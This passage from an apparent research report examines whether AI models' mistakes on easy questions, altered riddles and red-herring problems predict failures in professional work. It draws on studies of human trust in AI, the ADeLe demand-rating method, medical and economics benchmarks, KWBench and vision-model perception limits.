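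The low figure for OSWorld is still a little surprising, because a model has to read a screen to use a computer. GPT-6 Astra did best of the five models on the easy questions but worst on OSWorld. At a minimum, good scores on simple picture questions don't guarantee a lead on visual work.

A high score on the easy test also does not mean that a model is ready for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer on Humanity's First Exam.

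### How many models would settle it?

A partial correlation of 0.3 between an easy test and a work test would be modest but useful to a buyer. A study would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 30 if the correlation were 0.5. These figures assume a single control and accurate scores on both tests, so a real study would need more models.

Kelly and colleagues scored 29 models, and the Scale Labs leaderboard has 15 entries, several of which are versions or settings of the same system. Running more models on freelance projects is expensive because experts have to judge every result by hand. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which ranked models almost correctly (0.90) but passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human reviewers did. Such a judge might be good enough for a study that only needs to rank the models.

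Adding scores from older models would supply more cases but bring back the problem of release dates. A more promising way to get many comparable cases is to run one model at several effort settings, with and without tools, and check whether its easy-task and work scores rise and fall together. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would suit this well because its family pass^4 nearly doubles between low and maximum effort. If its freelance score hardly changed over that range, that would be good evidence that whatever the extra effort fixes on easy questions matters little for the freelance projects.

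## Can people or statistical tools foresee which tasks a model will fail?

People choosing a model compare overall performance, but people already using one want to know which tasks it will fail. Most people predict this by judging the model as they would a person. Managers would rarely give a tax return to a colleague who couldn't count the letters in a word, so they hesitate to give one to a model that can't.

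### Why easy mistakes count against people

This reasoning works for people because those who are bad at easy tasks are usually bad at hard ones too. Suppose good bookkeepers get a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. One wrong sum then makes the odds that a bookkeeper is bad 20 times higher. On a hard tax question, where good bookkeepers fail 60% of the time and bad ones 90%, a failure makes those odds only 1.5 times higher. Success is more informative on the hard question. A correct answer there makes the odds that the bookkeeper is good 4 times higher, while a correct sum makes them only about 1.2 times higher.

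Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same logic to AI, and whether it holds there. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to people online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and it failed about a fifth of the questions people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard. Failing an easy question therefore didn't indicate that it would do worse on harder ones.

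When 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results, they gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest. They overestimated its performance on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones.

Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised a prediction about a different question. By the paper's estimates, a failure on an easy question lowered their confidence about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, while a success on a hard question raised it about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. In this experiment, successes on hard questions therefore distorted people's expectations more than failures on easy ones did. That may be partly because the question they were predicting was always hard, so success on another hard question seemed directly relevant.

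Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of topics. Their participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law and logic puzzles.

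For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, would not affect what they expected on arithmetic. When people did generalise, their judgements were regular enough for a small language model to predict. It predicted that people would change their expectations 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would lower people's confidence in the AI's ability in chemistry, while a right answer would do little to raise it.

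### Too much trust and too little

The habit can make people use AI too much or too little. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or to an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants saw whether each choice succeeded, then chose whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

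The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would average 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. Rejecting the AI because it made mistakes on easy problems would therefore have produced fewer right answers than using it for everything. However, these success rates were chosen for the experiment, and the order could be reversed in other jobs.

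When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants relied on it completely, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". The share who chose the best plan was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced complete reliance but did not make people more likely to choose the best plan. The researchers think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard.

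Too little trust is also harder to correct than too much. Someone who stops using a model after a silly error no longer sees how it does on other tasks, so they get no evidence against their low opinion of it. An overly trusting user still sees the model's results and can discover its mistakes by checking them.

The evidence closest to real use comes from Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five of its real answers, the last two of which were useless. Half the participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where in the car to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The rest saw strange mistakes, such as answering the same question by discussing brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

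The strange errors reduced people's confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, 80% more than the plausible ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange errors chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used it, compared with 3.3% of the second, but those percentages represent only about six and fifteen people. Dewey matches questions to a stock of human-approved answers, so a bizarre mismatch doesn't mean that its advice is generally bad. Users found most of its answers very useful.

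#### Can a better model do worse in use?

A model that can do more may be less useful if its abilities are harder to guess. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not ordinary calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic problems and get only correct answers. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

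Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They measured how well people's expectations, as predicted by the small language model, matched what each of eight models got right. The match was best for GPT-4 when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst for GPT-4 when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. In that case GPT-4 scored 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. The difference is tiny for a sample of 500 question pairs, so it only hints that people trust stronger models too much where errors are costly.

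Other studies point to similar habits. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a set of decision problems, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, based on tests with requests such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. The two later papers suggest that people still judge AI by human standards, but neither covers what people conclude from a failure.

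### Rating what a task demands

A statistical tool called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is meant to predict failures better by listing what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes the method. All the paper's results come from written benchmark questions, not from simulated or deployed work.

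The method starts by rating each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and its volume, or how much there is to do. Ten simple additions marked as a single question are easier to get wrong than one addition, although they need no more mathematical ability. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by chance. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written guidelines.

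The researchers then estimate a model's abilities from its answers to those questions. For each scale, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher, calculate the model's success rate at each level, and fit a falling curve to these rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 in logic gets only about half of the level-4 logic questions right.

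The result is a profile that anyone can compare with a new task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Call the four scales attention, logic, science and understanding other minds. The task needs two levels more logic than the model has, so the model will probably fail. If its logic curve had a slope of 1, a figure invented for this example, its chance of meeting that demand would be

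1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2)) = 12%

Teaching the model more science wouldn't help, because it already has more than enough. Simplifying the logic to level 1 would raise the chance to

1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2)) = 73%

Zhou and colleagues make the forecasts with a random forest, a program that combines many small decision trees. It learns from the model's past results how the ratings relate to success, then estimates the probability of success on each new question.

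### How accurate are the forecasts?

One score for such forecasts is the AUROC, the chance that the tool gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The table gives averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe's ratings | Word statistics | Fine-tuned language model |
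|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The word-statistics method represents each question by the average meaning of its words. The fine-tuned language model reads the question and learns to predict success directly. The fine-tuned model did as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but ADeLe predicted better on whole tasks or benchmarks left out of the training data. New work is more like the left-out tasks, so ADeLe's advantage on them matters more than the equal results on familiar ones.

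On familiar tasks, ADeLe's predicted probabilities of success differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 points for the fine-tuned model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the average differences were 4 points for ADeLe and 12 for the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed at a task. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, not the share of forecasts that were correct. The distinction matters because a forecaster who always predicted success for OpenAI's o1 would have been right 84% of the time without identifying any of its failures.

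Forecasts also worsened more for o1 than for GPT-4o when the tasks were unfamiliar. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. This is discouraging because most current models can reason in writing, as o1 does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail.

Some of the tool's success comes from factors other than ability. Zhou and colleagues found that three ratings alone, for unusualness, volume and how hard the answer is to guess, predicted results fairly well. A tool can score well by rating long questions as riskier than short multiple-choice ones, which is useful but provides little evidence of what a model can do.

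### Is any task easy enough to be safe?

People want to know which tasks they can give a model without checking its work. An earlier study by Lexin Zhou and others, published in *Nature* in 2024, found no range of difficulty in which the models of that time were free of errors. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of that study, people's predictions of AI performance also became less reliable as systems became more capable.

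ADeLe's curves show a similar pattern for models up to early 2025. Even at zero demand, they don't always start at 100%, and they start far lower for weak models. The researchers describe this starting value as a kind of base reliability, but it is an extrapolation, because none of the 16,108 questions had a demand of zero on every scale.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but even GPT-6.2 Astra made some on Humanity's First Exam. Proving that a model can safely be given a range of tasks would take a lot of checking. If a model answered 1,000 easy questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

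### What do easy tasks demand?

Knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't tell us much about what it requires. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Almost any adult can answer the question of where Sally will look for the marble: in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the ADeLe paper, gives another example. Models that can do advanced mathematics may struggle to play Pokémon, which seems simpler but requires them to handle a very long record of the game.

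The high rating for the marble question also shows a problem with the scales. In principle, it should take a group of about 10,000 people to be almost certain that someone can answer a level-4 question correctly, but a handful would be enough for the marble question. The ratings may therefore be least dependable for tasks that people find effortless, which are the tasks this report is about.

Still, listing the abilities a task demands could make a failure on an easy task more informative. A model that recommends walking to the repair dock, leaving behind the boat that needs repair, has missed the relevant fact. Repeated failures of this kind would be a reason to check the model's work on tasks that score high on ADeLe's scale for identifying relevant information, such as finding the one unusual clause in a lease. They wouldn't be a reason to distrust its arithmetic. Someone who knows only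 that the question was easy can't tell which tasks to check, and is likely to distrust all of the model's work or none of it.

A miscounted mug is harder to rate with ADeLe v1.0, which covers only text and has no scale for vision. Its ratings also describe what a task requires of any solver. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same battery, defines them as the demands a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly. The ratings can therefore miss obstacles that exist only for a particular model, such as an odd response to one picture.

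ADeLe would be of limited use for predicting the failures on Humanity's First Exam, where models often failed one prompt but solved close variants of it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same ADeLe ratings. The tool would then give all the variants about the same chance of success, so it could not identify which one a model would fail.

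A realistic average is still useful, even if it doesn't identify which items a model will get wrong. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 stocktaking photographs and a 99.9% chance on each of 1,000 typed invoices. A manager should expect about 100 errors in the photographs and one in the invoices, and can assign the checkers to the photographs. On this view, claim (b) could hold for broad kinds of task even though one failure is weak evidence about the next similar question.

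In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team says that ADeLe needs updating before it can make such forecasts for current systems, because much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the team developed the first version. The team asks other researchers to help extend it.

### Do models fail in the same groups of tasks?

Another approach is to group tasks that the same models fail, without first deciding what the tasks require. The ADeLe Team objects to methods that rely on differences between models. If every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the method can't detect that ability because it explains none of the differences between their scores. The analysis could therefore miss a weakness in counting overlapping objects if all the models shared it.

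A model with only one to three underlying abilities could still be jagged, although the team also argues that it could not. Those few dimensions describe how models differ from one another, and models that differ only in overall strength could all have the same weak spots. Different models tend to fail the same prompts on Humanity's First Exam, which suggests that they share some of their weak spots.

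*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 questions from six benchmarks mainly by which of 18 models had failed them. 86.7% of the groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, and some combined general knowledge with programming. The study then left out each model in turn and used the most similar remaining model to predict which groups the omitted model would mostly fail. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for predictions based on what most models did.

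The data give strong reasons to doubt that failures really spread across subjects like this. If they did, a failed knowledge question could warn of trouble in programming. At least one leading model failed 98% of the questions from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 91% of those from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only 18% of those from HumanEval, a set of programming problems similar to MBPP. The MBPP and MMLU rates are so high that they look like faults in the scoring. These two benchmarks also supply 809 of the 836 questions failed by every leading model used for selection, so a faulty scorer could have made unrelated questions look alike.

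Missing results could have had the same effect. Twelve of the 18 models had no scores on three of the benchmarks, including both sets of programming problems, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average.

Saban also applied the method to conversations and agentic tasks, and presents the clear groups it found as evidence that the method works beyond single questions. The largest group of conversations consisted mostly of the longest ones, and all five models failed these regardless of the skill being tested. But because Saban built new groups for each kind of task, the results don't show whether a model that fails a certain group of questions will also fail related agentic tasks. To find out, someone would have to form the groups from questions alone and then check whether they predict the same models' failures in agentic tasks.

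## Do errors on altered puzzles recur in professional tasks?

Claim (d) is about why a model fails two kinds of task, whereas grouping failures can show that it fails them together. The usual explanation for errors on altered puzzles is that a familiar pattern leads the model to give a familiar answer and overlook the detail that makes that answer wrong. If so, models should make the same kind of error at work when a case looks standard except for one detail that changes the correct answer.

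### A riddle and a payment library

In an old riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only the goat, one crossing is enough, but a model may still have the farmer row back and forth.

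In a language model's training text, a farmer, a goat and a boat mostly appear with the seven-crossing solution, so the model is likely to start writing that solution. Leaving out the wolf and cabbage changes only a few words of the question, which may not be enough to prevent this. Once the model has written the first step, it is even more likely to write the second.

If this explanation is right, the model's wrong answers to the altered riddle should usually be seven crossings, the correct answer to the original, rather than three or five. A model that was simply bad at planning would make a wider variety of mistakes.

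An invented example shows the same error in programming. Many payment services take amounts in cents, so programmers write a $20 charge as 2000. One company's own payment library takes dollars instead, which is stated in its documentation. An agent reads the documentation but still writes 2000, and the customer pays $2,000. The code runs without an error message, and 2000 would be correct with the usual kind of library. If the agent also writes the automatic tests, they may contain the same mistake and pass.

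Wu and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), asking GPT-4 to use an imaginary version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. It did much worse than in ordinary Python, although the change is easy to state. The programs were short, and the model is now very old. A current agent can run its code and often notice wrong output, though that wouldn't help with the $2,000 charge.

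### The 2024 tests and newer models

Two 2024 papers popularized this argument. "Alice in Wonderland" asked models questions such as how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models said one. GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in school word problems, and in one version added a single irrelevant clause, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

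Newer models do much better on such questions. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7% of Tang's trick questions right, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got 80.3% in early 2026. Errors of this kind still made up 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, which tested later models.

Better scores on riddles don't prove that the underlying cause of the errors is gone, because a model can learn the traps. The eight models Tang tested averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, such as how soon lily pads will cover a pond, and Tang suggests that the classic examples were in their training data. They averaged 40% on questions like the one about the boat and the repair dock. A model trained on many altered riddles may learn the alteration as one more familiar pattern, which would raise its riddle score without helping it detect an odd clause in a lease.

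### Patients who don't fit the pattern

Medicine offers the closest professional match to an altered puzzle. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 exam-style questions in which a decisive detail rules out the answer that a familiar cue suggests. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, a drug that medical texts often mention alongside bleeding in the brain. This patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, but GPT-4o still considered it possible. In response to another question, o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

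The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, and five doctors averaged 66%. The doctors had two hours for the test, and most of them answered wrong on each of 20 of the 100 questions, so not all the questions were easy for people. Some doctors may have fallen for the same cues as the models. The models date from 2024 or around the turn of 2025, and the researchers wrote the questions to exploit this weakness, so the scores don't measure how often the weakness would affect real patients.

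*MedEinst* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on diagnosis, using pairs of ordinary and altered cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed about 54% of the ordinary cases correctly but scored about 10% to 15% on a measure of robustness to the alterations. The alterations misled Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% of the time, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests that stronger models may have learned the usual associations so thoroughly that they filter out evidence against them. But a model that misses nearly half of the ordinary cases may also fail an altered one because it lacks knowledge of the disease.

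#### When only the answer options change

Another experiment changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 questions.

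| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would do equally well on both versions, since the medicine is the same. The large drops in score are good evidence that exam scores overstate what these older models could do. They are weaker evidence that the models relied on familiar answers, because the familiar answer was no longer on the list and we can't tell from their mistakes whether they would have chosen it. A model may also tend to avoid "none of the above", which would be a problem in exams but hardly in a clinic. Nobody gave the altered questions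 to doctors for comparison.

Memory of the exam could explain part of the loss. *From Small to Large* (2026) showed twelve current models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about 25% of them, and models that reconstructed more tended to score higher on the ordinary exam. A result this high suggests that the models had seen many of the questions before, although some may be easy to guess from their options. If a model remembers a question, changing an option would remove an advantage that it would not have with a new patient.

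*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* alters only questions that the model has already answered correctly, which helps separate errors caused by the alteration from errors caused by missing knowledge. This doesn't exclude lucky guesses, though. A model that guesses right on a four-option question will probably guess wrong the next time, whether or not the question is altered.

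### An economics exam with red herrings

The largest experiment, reported in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), tested models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems with and without a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Akimitsu wrote the problems, each with one verifiable answer, and kept them private so that models could not have seen them. The problems had a median length of 226 words, and the red herrings were about 37 words long. The 38 models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, for a planned total of 45,600 responses.

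The red herrings lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from roughly 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the effect of the red herrings.

These are expert problems, so the result shows that irrelevant details can mislead models well beyond riddles and school arithmetic. But this error differs from the one on altered puzzles, where a model ignores a detail that matters. If a model ignored the red herring in one of Akimitsu's problems and gave the usual solution to the original, it would still be right.

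The two errors could still share a cause if the red herring triggers a familiar solution. For example, a sentence about the minimum wage in a problem about working hours might lead a model to solve a standard minimum-wage problem instead. Akimitsu thinks the passages mislead models early, when a model identifies the type of problem. Testing this would require checking whether the wrong answers were right for the problem the red herring suggested. The graders recorded whether the answer and the reasoning were correct, but they did not record whether wrong answers fit the suggested problem.

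#### Can a model tell which problems will mislead it?

In a separate part of the experiment, models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings correlated only weakly (−0.185) with the models' accuracy on the clean versions. The models could recognise the hardest problems, since accuracy was 38% in the quarter they rated hardest. But accuracy was about 67% in each of the two easiest quarters, so the ratings didn't help decide which answers to check within that half.

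Red herrings lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. But in the hardest quarter, 42% of the combinations of model and problem never produced a right answer even without a red herring, so their accuracy couldn't fall. After Akimitsu excluded combinations with a success rate below 20%, the trend was no longer statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that models are most easily misled when they are confident.

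The models also rated problems with red herrings as slightly easier than the clean versions, by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance. When models explained their work, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about 85% of the time, with or without a red herring. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore miss most of these errors.

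### The usual document for an unusual situation

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) comes closer to professional work. Its 223 tasks are realistic simulations with no live clients, and most are based on real professional incidents. Models get the kind of files that a professional would receive. Each task looks like a routine request, but facts in the files call for a different approach, and nothing in the prompt points to them.

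In one task, the model has to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has made three colleagues quit. The files also show that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who looks after three critical systems. Maloo argues that the plan may end up as evidence in court, so it should set only goals that the engineer can meet alone. If a goal depended on colleagues, the engineer could blame a failure on their lack of cooperation. Every leading model wrote the usual coaching plan and scored zero.

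This fits the prediction from the riddle, because the usual plan would have been reasonable for an ordinary employee. In another task, a scheme pays staff for finding software bugs, and the number found has risen by 316%. Every model praised the scheme's success, and none noticed that the developer who had written the faulty code found 67% of the bugs.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing 27.9% of the tasks. This sounds disastrous, but a response passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion, and there are usually five. If a model met each one independently 77.5% of the time, it would pass

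0.775⁵ = 28%

of the tasks. So the pass rate doesn't mean that models misunderstood nearly three quarters of the situations. On the tasks that it failed, Opus 4.6 still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness and detail. Whether such a response is mostly good or worthless depends on the job. A plan that loses a lawsuit isn't much better for being well formatted.

Maloo reports that the same models can explain the relevant ideas, such as conflicts of interest, when asked directly. That suggests they have the knowledge but fail to use it, which is what Tang believes happens with the boat question. However, explaining an idea is easier than applying it to a folder of files. Maloo acknowledges that nobody has rerun the tasks with a hint about the real problem. A sharp rise in scores would show that the difficulty lies in recognising the problem, while without one, the models may be unable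 to solve it.

The failures may also come from how models are trained. Maloo suggests that training models to be helpful and follow instructions discourages them from questioning a request or suspecting the people involved. A model might notice the engineer's lawsuit and still write the coaching plan because the manager asked for it. The result would look the same as if the model had missed the lawsuit, but altered riddles would be a poor test for this cause.

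There is no human baseline either, so experienced managers might also have written the usual plan. One AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged all the responses, including its own. The scores are therefore better evidence that such errors happen than of how often professionals would avoid them.

### Do reasoning models avoid the trap?

Reasoning before answering may help a model account for the changed detail instead of giving the familiar answer. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost 26 to 38. All six had instructions to work step by step, so writing out some reasoning did not prevent the larger losses in the other four. Because there were only two reasoning models, something else about them might also explain the difference.

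Akimitsu found no such protection on the economics exam. The first four columns of the table below come from that experiment, and the last column gives each loss as a share of the answers that were right without a red herring.

| Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
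| Can reason but did not (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The three groups' accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points, and the differences could easily be chance. The models that reasoned lost only about half as large a share of their right answers as those that couldn't. But their errors rose by a larger proportion (34%, compared with 25%) because they made fewer errors to begin with. Reasoning would therefore offer some protection by the measure of a company that counts correct answers, but not by that of one that counts the errors it has to fix.

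Akimitsu similarly found a correlation of 0.00 between a model's accuracy on the clean problems and the number of points it lost. But the same loss is a smaller share of a better model's right answers, so better models aren't necessarily as easily misled. A loss of 12 points is 44% of the right answers of the weakest model, which scored 27.4% on the clean problems, but only 14% of those of the strongest, which scored 83.4%. Losses also varied a lot between individual models, ranging from 2 to 23 points among the strongest.

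On Tang's trick questions, extended thinking added only about three points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but sometimes made answers worse, perhaps because the model changed a correct first answer. GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions fell by 26.7 points. Each category has only five questions, so that drop amounts to a little more than one question, and the differences between categories are unreliable.

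Reasoning probably reduces these errors without eliminating them. None of these experiments includes the models released in autumn 2026, some of which made almost no errors on the text questions in Humanity's First Exam.

### Does sensitivity to wording fade as models improve?

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models to judge mathematical statements as true or false, each in several wordings with the same meaning. On the easier theorems, the more accurate models were much less sensitive to wording (the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.965). If this pattern always held, as it at first seems to, general progress might solve the problem.

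But this correlation is mostly a product of how they measured sensitivity. If a model judges a share p of a theorem's wordings correctly, its sensitivity on that theorem is

√(p(1 − p))

This measure is zero if the model gets every wording right or every wording wrong, and peaks at 0.5 when it gets half of them right. The nine models' accuracy on the easier theorems ranged from 86% to 96%. Across that range, higher accuracy almost automatically lowers the measure, from 0.35 to 0.20. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that the correlation follows from the formula.

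On a hundred harder theorems, the correlation was −0.415, which is not statistically significant with nine models. The paper concludes that accuracy and steadiness are linked only in one range of difficulty. But the formula may also explain much of the weaker correlation. Accuracy on the harder theorems ranged from 38% to 81%. Over that range, the formula's value rises from 0.39 at 81% accuracy to 0.50 at 50%, then dips to 0.49 at 38%, so a straight-line correlation would be weaker even if nothing about the models had changed. Neither figure is therefore good evidence about whether progress will make models less sensitive.

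A better comparison uses only the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in their original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. Haiku mostly made the same mistakes when the researchers repeated the questions, so these errors weren't random. More accurate models still tended to be more consistent across rewordings, but the relationship was weaker (−0.57). Models like Haiku were at a disadvantage because they could write at most 20 tokens, which left no room to reason. On the harder theorems, the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine.

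Sensitivity to wording was not a useful warning sign for other tasks. It correlated about as strongly with scores on a test of general facts (0.622) as with scores on a test of formal logic (0.625). If it revealed a specific weakness in reasoning, we would expect a stronger correlation with logic. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation with logic was 0.335, which could be due to chance with so few models. Both outcomes were scores on short tests, not professional tasks.

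The experiment also shows that altering a test can easily introduce errors. One theorem states that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. An automatic rewording changed this to the claim that a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of the two. That is false, because 3 divides 4 + 2 but not 4. Models that correctly treated the two statements as different lost marks. Seven of the fifteen rewordings of this type had similar faults, and removing them lowered the apparent failure rate from 22% to about 11%.

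### How far claim (d) holds

Claim (d) has fairly good support for exam questions. Kim and colleagues' medical questions are built like altered riddles, and models often chose the familiar answer even though a stated fact ruled it out. The cause is therefore not confined to riddles, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. For realistic work, the claim is plausible but unproven. Some model errors on KWBench fit the same explanation, but helpfulness or lack of skill could also have produced them. None of the experiments on altered professional material used live work.

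A convincing test would use pairs of real documents. Suppose a model reads 200 standard leases and the same 200 with one clause changed. It misstates that clause in 4 of the standard leases and 24 of the altered ones, and in 18 of those 24 it gives the standard term. That would be strong evidence that it was answering from the familiar version. Researchers could then tell the model to look for unusual terms, and give it a similar instruction for a set of altered riddles. If the instruction removed most of the errors in both, a shared cause would be much more likely.

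Even then, the errors might be rare in practice. In this invented example, changing the clause raises the error rate from 2% to 12%. If one lease in a hundred has such a clause, that adds one error per thousand leases. A landlord with fifty leases might never see one of these added errors, but a law firm that reviews 20,000 leases a year would expect about twenty. All of them would be in leases where the unusual clause was the main reason to read the document.

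## Do errors of simple perception matter for work with screens, charts and documents?

Models usually receive leases as text, but a lot of other work arrives as pictures, such as a screenshot of a booking form, a chart in a report or a scanned receipt. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, so we would most expect those failures to recur in work with pictures. They matter more when the job needs exact positions and counts and the model can't get them another way.

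### How a model takes in a picture

A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, first divides the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, has 80 rows of 80 patches, or 6,400 in total. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that holds information about the patch and its surroundings. Another layer converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the model processes them along with the question.

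Simple facts about a picture can get lost when a model converts it into vectors. Some systems shrink large pictures first, which can close a narrow gap between two lines. If two keys overlap within one patch, a single vector has to describe parts of both, and nothing marks where one key ends and the other begins. The vectors encode many things besides position, so a model may register an arrow and two doors but not which door the arrow points to. The encoder also typically processes the picture without the question, so it can't capture more detail in the part the question is about.

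The best-known early demonstration, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), tested four leading models on seven simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58%. Guessing would have scored 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. Some models got nearly everything right when the researchers put more space between the shapes or letters.

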